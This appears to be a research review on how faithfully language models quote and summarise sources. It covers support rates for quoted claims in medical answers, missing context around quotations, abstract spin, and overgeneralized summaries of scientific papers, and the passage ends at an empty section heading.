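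About 52% of Claude Opus 5's quoted claims had at least 35 words, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. The prompt limited the number of sentences, so Opus 5 may have fitted more into each one. For both models, longer claims were less likely to be strictly supported, but the drop was much steeper for Opus 5.

| Length of claim | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 words | 59.3% | 81.0% |
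| 25 to 34 words | 42.6% | 76.4% |
| 35 words or more | 28.1% | 72.1% |

Opus 5 has a lower support rate than GPT-5.4 in every row, so length cannot explain the whole gap. If Opus 5 had written the same mix of short and long claims as GPT-5.4 and kept its own support rate at each length, its strict rate would have been about 44.5% instead of 37.8%, which would close about a sixth of the gap. The estimate is rough because sentences of the same length can make different numbers of points.

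By the paper's averages, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both supplied about 1.2 characters of quotation for each character of claim, but Gemini's strict support rate was nearly twice as high. The amount of quoted text therefore does not explain the rest of the difference, which suggests that Gemini quoted passages that fitted its claims more closely.

Even a one-label answer can come with a quotation that doesn't support it. In *Show Your Work*, Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) gave three models the titles and abstracts of 200 cancer trials. The models had to classify each trial by whether it admitted patients with localized disease, metastatic disease or both, and to copy a supporting quotation. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 produced a valid verbatim quotation in 83.3% to 91.2% of runs. But a model judge found that the quotation supported the answer in only 48.0% to 78.8%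 of the cases where a model gave evidence. Perhaps this is because abstracts often imply which patients a trial admitted without stating it.

The same experiment offers some evidence that checking whether quotations support the answers also improves accuracy. When Windisch and colleagues kept only answers supported by their quotations, the models' scores for correct classification rose, but fewer trials received an answer.

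### How far to trust the judge

Zhang and colleagues' support figures all depend on a model judge. To test it, two people labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotations without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had rated 30 of these pairs fully supported and 30 partially supported, and had placed the other 10 in neither group. Both annotators were co-authors of the paper, so this was not an outside check.

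The researchers report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The first annotator agreed with the judge on 64 of the 70 pairs, so $p_o$ is 0.914. Based on how often each used each label, $p_e$ is 0.396, so kappa is 0.858. Kappa was 0.810 between the second annotator and the judge, and 0.853 between the two annotators. On this sample, the judge agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

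Whenever an annotator and the judge disagreed, the judge had given the claim less credit. Neither annotator rejected any of the 30 pairs that the judge had called fully supported, but one annotator considered four of its 30 "partially supported" pairs to be fully supported, and the other considered five. If the same proportions applied to Opus 5's 399 partially supported claims, its certified claim rate would be about 45% to 47%. Thirty pairs are too few for a precise correction, but they suggest that the published rates are somewhat too low.

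The figures depend on the judge. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, strict support was 38.9% for Opus 5 and 76.3% for GPT-5.4, almost the same as with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Grok 4.3 produced much lower figures, 29.6% and 64.1%. Kappa with DeepSeek V4 Flash was 0.788 for GPT-5-mini and 0.647 for Grok 4.3. The gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 was at least 34 points with all three judges, so the comparison between them is more dependable than either model's figure.

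Zhang and colleagues also used DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the fourteen models under test, to select the guideline sections, filter the claims, judge support and search for missing evidence. They saw no sign that judge models favoured their own answers or those of models from the same company, but they accept that they cannot rule out an effect from the earlier steps.

The answers also varied from run to run. The researchers ran the whole test three times, and Opus 5's certified claim rate was 37.1%, 43.4% and 43.2%. The main results, including the figure in the paper's abstract, all come from the first run. Opus 5's three-run average of 41.2% is a better single estimate. GPT-5.4 also scored lowest in the first run, with 75.6% against an average of 78.4%.

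### What these figures leave out

GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions from the guidelines, so the guidelines contained an answer to each one. Two clinical professionals reviewed an earlier set of 135 questions made with the same prompts. One approved all of them, and the other approved 130 and suggested rewording the other five. The questions therefore look reasonable, but clinicians also ask things that no guideline covers. Zhang and colleagues describe their test as close to a best case and expect that models could do worse when the evidence is missing.

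The answers were also only two or three sentences long. A deep research agent has to find its own sources and may write thousands of words, and this test doesn't show how its certified claim rate would compare.

The support judge sees only the question, the claim and the quotation, so it cannot detect a limit that the source states just outside the quoted words. For example, Jones and colleagues add in their notes on the aspirin recommendation that clinicians should advise aspirin only for people who have no allergy to it and have had no adverse events from it. The judge could still rate a claim that omits this restriction as fully supported if the quotation omits it too.

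*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a stricter fact-checking procedure. A model acting as an auditor must confirm that the quotations cover the whole claim, as Zhang and colleagues' judge does. As part of its verdict, it must also confirm separately that it has checked the text around them.

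## Checking the quoted words against their context

A claim can match its quotation on every point and still misrepresent the source, because the surrounding text can change the quotation's meaning or force. Such a quotation is accurate but out of context, and a checker has to open the source to catch it.

### How accurate words mislead

A statement may be qualified in the next sentence. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from its member organizations reviewed chatbots' answers to questions about the news. According to one source, a research group had recorded 219 weather disasters in 2024, had enough information to investigate 29 of them, and found that climate change had intensified 25 of those. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of "the 219 analyzed extreme weather events". A reader would think that climate change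 had intensified about 11% of the events investigated, when the researchers had found that it intensified 86%. ChatGPT was paraphrasing, but a report that quoted the total of 219 word for word could make the same mistake.

Quoted words may also state a hope or a hypothesis. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies of how often medical authors misrepresent the sources they cite. Its introduction includes the words "error rates have improved after misquotations received broad attention", but the clause begins "it is hoped that", and the analysis found no improvement. The introduction also cites earlier reviews that put the error rate between one in four and one in seven. Quoting that range as the paper's own finding would wrongly attribute the earlier estimates to Baethge and Jergas.

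AI-written text can similarly overstate a forecast by leaving out its probability. After the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, Gemini wrote that the United States Geological Survey had estimated that the death toll could exceed 10,000. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE objected that the survey's model had given a 35% probability of a toll between 10,000 and 100,000.

Sometimes a source reports a view that its author doesn't hold. Gemini credited the Belgian broadcaster VRT with the opinion that the AI revolution would not have happened without Nvidia, but VRT was quoting an economist. An author may also mention a figure to reject a common reading of it. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, gives a "ratio of quotation errors to references, which was 0.241". A report could quote this to support the claim that 24% of quotations are wrong. In the rest of the sentence,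 Mogull says that earlier researchers were incorrect to report the ratio as a percentage, and his own estimate is 14.5%.

When a sentence is quoted on its own, readers can lose track of who or what a pronoun refers to. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final". Only the earlier sentences show that this is about Croatia's football team and the World Cup. Similarly, "these patients" in a medical paper might mean everyone in the trial or only those who took every dose.

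A quoted figure may apply only to a subgroup. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints the abstract of a breast cancer trial with 400 patients. The abstract says that "In responding patients", the median duration of response was 19.0 months on treatment A and 10.8 months on comparator B. Quoted without that opening phrase, the figures sound like a large benefit, but only 17.5% of patients on each treatment responded. Across all patients, the median time before the cancer progressed was 5.4 months on treatment A and 3.4 months on comparator B, and the difference was not statistically significant.

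### Why a judge needs the surrounding text

Zhang and colleagues' judge misses limits stated outside the quoted words, and a more capable model given the same input would miss them too. Suppose one paper says "it is hoped that error rates have improved" and another says "we found that error rates have improved". If a report quotes only "error rates have improved", the judge gets the same input in both cases, although only the second paper supports the claim.

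A judge could flag some quotations as incomplete, such as one that mentions "these patients" without saying who they are. But "error rates have improved" gives no sign that anything is missing.

Once a program has matched a quotation to its source, it can also pass the surrounding paragraph to the judge with fairly little extra work. This would resolve most of the examples above, but not those where the limit on the claim is in another part of the document.

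### How far to read

A checker can start with the quoted words and read outwards:

1. Read the whole sentence, including anything that an ellipsis replaced. "It is hoped that" and "In responding patients" both stand in the same sentence as the words they limit.
2. Read the rest of the paragraph. Earlier sentences usually identify "they" or "these patients", and later ones may add an exception.
3. Find out whose statement it is. The introduction to a paper often describes other people's work, and a news article often reports what someone else said.
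4. In a research paper, find the same result in the results section, then read the limitations.
5. If the passage cites another source for the statement, open that source.

The fourth step matters because an abstract has little room for qualifications. Baethge and Jergas report in their abstract that 16.9% of quotations were incorrect, with a 95% confidence interval of 14.1% to 20.0%. They also mention there that the studies varied a lot, but only in the results section do they give the prediction interval, which means that a new study's error rate would probably fall between 5% and 46%. In the discussion, they advise readers not to rely on the exact estimates. "16.9% of quotations in medical papers are wrong" would match the abstract, but "about one in six, with wide variation between studies" would be more faithful to the paper.

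The fifth step deals with secondary quotations, where an author cites, for example, a review for a finding that the review took from an original study. These made up 5.3% of the quotations in the studies that counted them. Many researchers treat them as errors, partly because the reader doesn't find the claim in its original form and partly because secondary quotations have high error rates. The checker should follow the reference back to the original, compare the wording and scope there, and cite the original instead. An AI-written report may cite the original even though the agent saw only another page's quotation from it.

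A checker can't always read the original source. The EBU describes an answer in which Gemini cited a Wikipedia page for a claim about Elon Musk. Wikipedia attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in *Le Monde*. When the original is unavailable, the report should attribute the claim to the source the checker could read, or leave it out.

### Making a quotation stand alone

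Once the checker has found the missing context, the report needs to include enough of it. Rewriting a sentence so that a reader can understand it without the surrounding text is called decontextualization. Choi and colleagues set two conditions. Let $s$ be the original sentence, $c$ the sentences before it and $s'$ the rewritten version. Then $s'$ must be understandable alone, and

$$\text{meaning}(s' \mid \text{no context}) = \text{meaning}(s \mid c).$$

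"Meaning" here covers what must hold for the sentence to be true, but not what it merely implies. The football sentence therefore has to name Croatia's national team and the World Cup. It doesn't have to add that Croatia has never won the tournament, even though the original sentence would imply this if someone had asked.

Annotators applied this definition to thousands of sentences from Wikipedia. About 30% already stood alone, about 60% needed editing, and the annotators judged roughly 10% impossible to fix with small edits. The researchers had deliberately chosen sentences that were mostly easy to fix. They found news and technical articles harder, including those on medical topics, so a report that cites such sources will probably contain more sentences that small edits can't fix. For those sentences, the writer can also quote the preceding sentence.

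Decontextualizing a quotation doesn't replace reading the text around it. The definition of decontextualization counts only the sentences before the quoted one as context, so a rewritten sentence can meet the definition and still leave out an exception that comes afterwards.

A claim can also include too much context. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives an example in which a model's answer says that Ann Jansson won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. A checker could wrongly accept this based on a page about another woman with the same name. Adding "the Swedish footballer" makes clear which woman the claim is about. Adding her date of birth and club too would make the claim harder to confirm, because a page about the right woman might not mention them.

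Gunjal and Durrett propose choosing, from all the rewrites that identify the right person or event, the one that the most documents support:

$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M}} |\mathcal{E}(m)|$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of adequate rewrites and $\mathcal{E}(m)$ is the set of documents that fully support the rewrite $m$. The paper calls the result a molecular fact, as opposed to the short "atomic" facts that checking software often splits an answer into.

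To measure the harm from too little context, the researchers took 726 claims from model-written biographies of people who share a name. They ran an automatic checker on each claim against the Wikipedia pages of everyone with that name. When the claims had no added context, the checker correctly rejected only 22.4% of those that human annotators had marked as unsupported. The researchers then used GPT-4 Turbo to identify ambiguous names and add a distinguishing detail to those claims. This raised the figure to 38.8%, so the checker still accepted most of the unsupported claims.

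A second experiment measured the harm from adding too much context. Gunjal and Durrett used two other prompts to rewrite facts from ChatGPT's answers, and generated articles that supported every fact in an answer except one. With the stricter prompt, 1.7% of the rewritten claims failed the check because they unnecessarily included the unsupported fact, compared with 9.6% with the looser prompt.

The writer can put the added context in square brackets or in the sentence that introduces the quotation, so that software can still match the original words. The breast cancer figures need the words "in responding patients" but not the length of follow-up, which few readers would miss.

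### How often people and chatbots misrepresent sources

Human authors make these mistakes too, and medical researchers have been counting them since the 1980s. In their studies, a "quotation" is any statement with a reference, usually paraphrased. In a major error, the source typically does not support the claim at all. A minor error is a smaller discrepancy, such as writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

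Jergas and Baethge's *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015) estimated that 25.4% of quotations contained an error and 11.9% a major one. Their 2025 update, based on about 32,000 quotations, put these figures at 16.9% and 8.0%.

The lower figures do not show that authors became more careful. Many studies reported only the number of references they had checked, which inflates the error rate because authors often cite the same reference more than once. The average reference had 1.56 quotations, so 24 errors among 100 references would be 24 errors among 156 quotations, or about 15%. When Baethge and Jergas corrected for this in the 28 studies from their earlier review, the error rate fell from 25.4% to 17.0%.

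These rates cannot be compared with Claude Opus 5's certified claim rate because the human studies compare each claim with the whole source rather than with a short quotation. The closest figure is the 12.9% of Opus 5's claims that either overstated their quotations or added a point for which the search found no evidence. That comparison is still rough because Opus 5 did not have to find its own sources.

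EBU reports how often AI answers about the news lack context. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found that 14% had significant problems with context, meaning that they lacked information or viewpoints a non-expert would need to understand them. The rate was 23% for Copilot and around 10% for each of the others. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought Copilot did worst because its answers were the shortest.

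Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with quotation accuracy. The 14% figure covers all kinds of missing background, so it doesn't measure how often quotations were taken out of context. It also depends on who did the rating, since individual broadcasters reported between 4% and 24%. Among answers the BBC reviewed, the share with significant context problems fell from 22% to 13% in about six months. Companies have since replaced the models behind these products.

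Few readers will find the missing context themselves. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that only 4% of respondents to the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source. Some journalists in the EBU's audit also reported that checking a single answer could take several hours.

### When the abstract itself overstates the results

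Reading the text around a quotation does not help if that text is exaggerated too. Medical researchers use the word "spin" for reporting that makes a treatment look more beneficial than the results show. Yun and colleagues cite an earlier study that found spin in about 60% of abstracts from trials with no statistically significant effect on the main outcome they set out to measure.

The breast cancer abstract, for example, concludes that treatment A "was at least as effective as comparator B". The primary outcome was the time before the cancer progressed, and the confidence interval runs from a 26% lower rate of progression on treatment A to a 14% higher one. The trial therefore did not rule out that treatment A was somewhat worse. A report could quote the conclusion word for word, in context, and still pass the error on to its readers.

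A checker can catch this by finding the primary outcome in the methods, looking up its result, and comparing that result with the conclusion. In a version edited to remove the spin, the conclusion is that treatment A "was not more effective". That is also a little too firm, because the trial did not rule out a modest benefit. "The trial found no significant difference in time to progression" would be safer.

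Yun and colleagues tested whether spin influences language models. They paired 30 cancer trial abstracts that contained spin with versions that Boutron and colleagues (2014) had edited to remove it. The abstracts in each pair differed in length by at most 25 words, and neutral labels replaced the treatment names. For each abstract, 22 models rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Their ratings were on average 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin. For the human experts in Boutron's experiment, the difference was 0.71 points.

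Failure to recognise spin does not fully explain its effect on the models' ratings. When Yun and colleagues asked whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. Spin still affected the ratings of models that scored above 80% on this question more than it affected the experts' ratings.

The spin also carried over into summaries. All 22 models rewrote the abstracts in plain language, and three models then rated the treatments from the summaries alone. Their ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract contained spin. No humans rated the summaries, and the experiment does not show whether summarising made the spin worse.

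Asking the models to decide whether the abstract contained spin before rating the treatment reduced the average difference from 3.38 to 1.14 points. In a trial of cervical screening, for example, GPT-4o Mini originally gave the version with spin a 7 and the edited version a 3. With the new prompt, it gave them a 4 and a 2. Telling the models whether the abstract contained spin was less effective, leaving a difference of 1.94 points.

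The researchers repeated the test on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, using GPT-4o to remove the spin. The original difference was smaller than in the first test, at 1.99 points, and the new prompt reduced it by less. The models in both tests are also older than those Zhang and colleagues studied, so current models may respond differently. Baethge and Jergas have simpler advice for authors, which is to read the paper and not quote from its abstract. This advice also suits anyone building a deep research agent.

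## Checking summaries of scientific papers for overgeneralization

A report usually summarises more of a paper than it quotes, and software can't check a summary by matching strings. Someone has to compare the summary's scope with the paper's. Peters and Chin-Yee, whose dulaglutide example appeared earlier, did this for 4,900 summaries by ten language models.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers collected 200 research abstracts, taking the 25 most recent from each of eight journals, counting back from December 2023. Four were general medical journals: *The Lancet*, *The New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*. The others were *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Human Behaviour* and *Psychological Science in the Public Interest*. The researchers also collected 100 full articles from the medical journals, all reporting prospective clinical studies.

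The researchers chose GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2 in January 2024. In March 2025 they added ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. These models date from 2023 to early 2025, and their makers have since released several generations of newer models. The researchers used some models through a programming interface, where they could control the settings, and others through the public website, as most people would. Of the 4,900 summaries, 4,300 were of abstracts and 600 were of full articles.

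The researchers compared three prompts. In the simple prompt, they only asked for a summary. In the systematic prompt, they told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, a phrase that had improved accuracy in earlier research. In the accuracy prompt, they told it not to introduce any inaccuracies.

Two people then coded each original text and each summary. They coded a text's conclusions as generalized if the text contained at least one statement of results that was a generic, was in the present tense or gave advice, and as restricted otherwise. Peters and Chin-Yee had a third person code 100 of the texts without knowing which were summaries. Kappa, the measure of agreement described earlier, ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, so the rules are clear enough for different people to apply consistently.

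Each text gets a single yes or no, so a summary that broadens one finding counts the same as one that broadens six. A summary also can't count as an overgeneralization if the abstract already contained any generalized statement. This was true of only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts but 88 of the other 100. With the simple prompt, each of the four older models produced between 83 and 91 summaries of those other abstracts that contained a generalized statement, close to the 88 abstracts that already had one. Nearly all the evidence of overgeneralization comes from the medical abstracts, and the researchers gave the newer models only those.

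### Two ways of counting

ChatGPT-4o's results with the simple prompt show how the counts work. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had generalized conclusions. Of ChatGPT-4o's 100 summaries, 65 did. The net increase is 45, but the model changed more than 45 texts. It broadened 48 abstracts and narrowed 3:

$$20 + 48 - 3 = 65$$

Peters and Chin-Yee report both the 48 and the net figure of 45, which is lower because a narrowed abstract cancels out a broadened one. But a reader misled by one summary gets no benefit from excessive caution in another.

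Both figures are out of 100, but only 80 of the abstracts had restricted conclusions that a model could broaden. ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of those 80 (60%), and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened 71 (89%). These percentages are more useful for estimating how likely a model is to overgeneralize a carefully worded abstract.

The table gives the net increase per 100 medical abstracts.

| Model | Simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
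|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude 2 | −1 | Not tested | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | Not tested | Not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | Not tested | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |

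The paper's abstract gives a range of 26–73% for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B. The range covers all three prompts, and its two ends come from different models.

Peters and Chin-Yee found no statistically significant difference between the Claude models' summaries and the original abstracts, and they recommend Claude for summarizing science. Claude broadened conclusions less than most of its rivals, but the newer versions still tended to broaden them. With the simple prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened the conclusions of 22 abstracts and narrowed those of 2. If its summaries were no more likely than the abstracts to contain generalized conclusions, chance would produce a split this uneven only about four times in 100,000. The researchers' regression estimates each model's effect alongside those of temperature, prompt and repeated testing, which probably explains why its estimate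 for Claude is less certain.

The paper lists ChatGPT-4.5 among the six models whose summaries were significantly broader than the abstracts, but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although their results were close. ChatGPT-4.5 had a net increase of 21 and a p-value of 0.047, while Claude had a net increase of 20 and a p-value of 0.064. Neither p-value meets the stricter threshold of 0.025 that the researchers set to allow for running several analyses.

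The researchers also conclude that newer models tended to overgeneralize more, perhaps because training on human preferences rewards confident, broadly applicable answers. This is mostly right within each model family. The net increase rose from LLaMA 2 to LLaMA 3.3, from Claude 2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from GPT-3.5 Turbo to ChatGPT-4o, before falling with ChatGPT-4.5. But with the simple prompt, four of the six newer models scored lower than both GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2. The researchers also used most of the newer models through their websites and the older ones through the API, so the comparison mixes differences between models with differences in settings.

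### Reading the odds ratios

Peters and Chin-Yee report many of their comparisons as odds ratios, which are easy to mistake for ratios of percentages. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are

$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

When 20% of texts have generalized conclusions, the odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. When 65% do, the odds are 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. The odds ratio is therefore

$$\frac{1.86}{0.25} \approx 7.4,$$

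although 65% is only 3.25 times 20%. The gap between the two ratios is small for rare events and grows as events become common.

The paper's regression gives odds ratios of 9 for ChatGPT-4o and 39 for LLaMA 3.3 70B. These differ from the ratio in the example because the regression adjusts for the other conditions. The paper describes the summaries as 9 and 39 times more likely to contain generalized conclusions, which can't be literally true for the medical abstracts. Since 20% of those abstracts already contained generalized conclusions, their summaries could be at most five times as likely to contain them.

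Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries of the 100 full articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts write short summaries of medical research for doctors. The odds of generalized conclusions were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles themselves.

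The paper's abstract describes the odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely". If 30% of the expert summaries contained generalized conclusions, that odds ratio would put the models' share at about 68%, a little over twice as high. The difference would still be large, but this comparison included no Claude model, so it does not represent language models in general.

### The accuracy prompt and the temperature setting

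Asking for accuracy made most of the models generalize more. Across the experiment, the odds of generalized conclusions were 1.90 times as high with the accuracy prompt as with the simple one (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The systematic prompt made no significant difference overall.

Individual models differed widely from the average. Under the accuracy prompt, the net increase rose by 4 for LLaMA 3.3 70B, 15 for ChatGPT-4o and 41 for DeepSeek. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved, broadening 14 abstracts with the simple prompt and 8 with the accuracy prompt, and its net increase fell from 11 to 4.

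Peters and Chin-Yee cautiously suggest that the instruction might resemble telling people not to think of a pink elephant, which tends to make them think of one. They did not test this idea, and it doesn't explain Claude's improvement. The wording may also matter, because "inaccuracies" could suggest wrong numbers or invented facts, and a model could avoid both while changing "was effective" to "is effective". The experiment did not include a prompt that told models to keep the population, the quantities and the tense, so its result is no reason to avoid such specific instructions. The researchers recommend having software add an instruction to report results in the past tense.

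Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing its next word. At 0, the model nearly always picks the most probable word. The researchers collected 400 summaries at temperature 0 and found that the odds of generalized conclusions were 76% lower than at 0.7. If 65% of summaries had generalized conclusions at 0.7, 76% lower odds would mean a share of about 31% at 0. The setting is easy to change through a programming interface, but users of a chatbot's website often can't see it.

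### Is a broader summary a worse one?

In his essay *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch accepts that the experiment detects changes of wording but doubts that all of them are errors. He objects, among other things, to using the abstract as the standard. He argues that abstracts in leading medical journals are brief and cautious, whereas researchers use the discussion section to explain what their results might mean. A summary that goes further than the abstract may therefore claim less than the researchers do elsewhere in the paper.

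Some evidence goes against this picture of abstracts. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B rate how strongly each section of articles in eight journals stated the main result. The discussion made the weakest claim in six of the journals. In *Healthcare*, the closest of the eight to Peters and Chin-Yee's medical journals, the abstract made the strongest. All the ratings came from one model and all the journals from one publisher, so the pattern may not hold in *The Lancet*. The ratings also cover only the main result, and discussions contain a lot of speculation about other things.

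If abstracts do overclaim, the experiment has a different weakness. A summary that repeats an exaggerated abstract isn't marked as overgeneralizing, and one that corrects the exaggeration is marked as narrowing the claim. Peters and Chin-Yee's defence is that a plain summary should claim no more than its source. Their test of full articles also answers part of Grawitch's complaint, because it compared summaries with the whole paper. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 6.72 times as high in the models' summaries as in the articles.

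Grawitch also points out that a change of tense is enough to count as an error. In one of the paper's examples, an abstract reported that, among adults with obesity, weight-loss surgery "was associated with" fewer obesity-related cancers and cancer deaths than no surgery. DeepSeek wrote that the study concluded that surgery "is associated with" fewer of both. Its summary kept the population, the comparison and the word "associated", and attributed the finding to the study. Few readers would act differently after reading DeepSeek's version.

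The published counts suggest that, in practice, a summary counts as overgeneralized when it states a result in the present tense and the abstract does not. For the four older models, Peters and Chin-Yee list how many summaries moved from the past to the present tense, from a quantity to a generic, and from description to advice. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, the total number of broadened abstracts equals the number of shifts to the present tense. With the simple prompt, for example, GPT-4 Turbo broadened 41 of the 200 abstracts, and 41 of its summaries shifted to the present tense. The definitions make this likely, since generics and most advice are in the present tense.

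Tense is still a warning sign. GPT-4 Turbo introduced generics in 51 summaries. Some of the abstracts it summarized already had a present-tense statement, so it often dropped quantities as well. But top medical journals commonly report results in the past tense. If *NEJM Journal Watch* does the same, part of the odds ratio of 4.85 reflects a difference in house style. Readers can't tell from the counts how large that part is, because the paper does not separate harmless changes of tense from harmful ones.

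Grawitch argues most broadly that a summary should help readers make sense of a study, which takes some interpretation. Peters and Chin-Yee agree that broad statements can be useful and sometimes justified. They also accept that *NEJM Journal Watch* is a special case, because its writers are experts addressing other experts, and that a university press office might exaggerate more. Both sides would probably accept a summary that labeled which parts were interpretation.

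Staying within the source matters more in a report with citations, because readers will attribute any inference the model adds to the cited paper. A writer who wants to go further can state the finding as the researchers did, then put the wider conclusion in a separate sentence and cite evidence for it.

### How readers understand generics

Whether a change of tense matters depends partly on how people read it. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 432 people. Of these, 192 were laypeople, who had at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 had a graduate or professional degree, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. The study also collected 100 sets of responses from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

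Each participant read 18 one-sentence conclusions from recent research, half in psychology and half in biomedicine. Each conclusion had a generic version, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", a past-tense version, and a version hedged with "might" or "the study suggests that". Participants saw six conclusions in each form. They rated each one on five-point scales for generalizability (from "only to the people studied" to "all people"), credibility, and impact (how likely they were to read more about the finding, share it or use it).

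Averaged over all groups, the past tense lowered generalizability ratings by 0.36 points compared with the generic version, and hedging lowered them by 0.30, both modest shifts on a five-point scale. The past tense slightly raised credibility ratings, by 0.05 points, while hedging lowered them by 0.14. Both versions lowered impact ratings by less than a tenth of a point.

The groups differed more in how they read the generic version. The table shows how far each group's average rating was above or below that of laypeople.

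| Group | Generalizability | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

A scientist who writes "statins reduce the risk" may therefore mean something narrower than the public thinks. The researchers had expected laypeople to give the highest ratings, but both models gave higher ones. Models may write so many generics partly because they treat them as widely applicable and highly credible, though the experiment doesn't establish that link.

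High ratings are not necessarily mistakes. Many trials support the claim about statins, and DeepSeek often justified its ratings with related findings or scientific consensus. The researchers didn't measure what participants already knew about each topic. Some participants may have rated how broad a sentence sounded instead of how broadly they thought the finding applied.

Moving from the generic to the past tense reduced psychologists' generalizability ratings by about half a point more than laypeople's. Peters and colleagues conclude that advising authors to use the past tense may not reliably stop the public from overgeneralizing. This weakens the recommendation in the earlier paper. It also suggests that the totals in that paper overstate the harm from some tense changes, because many lay readers would have taken the original wording broadly too. Naming the people studied may well be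 a better safeguard than using the past tense, but the experiment did not compare the two.

At the end, participants chose the best way to report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect of a treatment called XYZ. Of the people who chose, 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", 16% preferred the past tense, and 6% preferred the plain generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment". Several disliked "might" because it seemed to convey almost nothing. DeepSeek also chose "suggests" most often, in 56% of its responses. ChatGPT-5 most often chose the plain generic (52%), and wrote in one response that hedging "can dilute the message".

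All the participants came from Western countries, and they read the conclusions without the surrounding text. A reader of a full report would have more information, perhaps including the size and length of the trial.

### Overgeneralization by human authors

Language models learned to write from human texts, and those texts overgeneralize too. In *Generalization bias in science* (2022), Peters, Krauss and Braganza argue that scientists have a bias toward extending findings automatically, so they often generalize without meaning to and without enough evidence. The usual view is that researchers decide deliberately whether their results apply beyond the sample. The paper bases its theory on earlier work in the cognitive sciences and includes no new measurements of how often the bias occurs.

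In Peters and Chin-Yee's data, 88 of the 100 abstracts from the non-medical journals already had generalized conclusions. The coders did not assess the evidence, and some of those conclusions were surely justified, but a summary written in the same style would not have stood out.

Broad claims are becoming more common in AI research. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examined 18,565 abstracts of studies that evaluated AI models. The odds that an abstract made a claim about a whole class of models, such as "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", rose by 23% with each year of publication, which would multiply the odds by about 2.8 over five years. A study of one small model can't support such a claim, and a report that cites the abstract will probably repeat the claim.

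Hedges have also become less common in machine-learning abstracts. *SciZoom* (2026) compared abstracts from before and after language models came into wide use. Words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" stayed almost constant. Models may be removing hedges when researchers use them for writing, but other changes in the field could also explain the drop. If models are responsible, later models will summarise abstracts that earlier models made more confident.

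Press releases are another source of exaggeration. Peters and Chin-Yee cite work by Sumner and colleagues (2016) on press releases and health news as evidence that scientists and reporters often exaggerate. The announcement of their own paper is a small example. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* opens with the claim that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. That figure comes from one model with the accuracy prompt, the worst result in the experiment, and the researchers did not check whether the broader conclusions were inaccurate. The announcement also repeats the claim that chatbots were nearly five times as likely as people to generalize. An agent that found this page before the paper could quote it exactly and still mislead readers.

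### Evidence on later models

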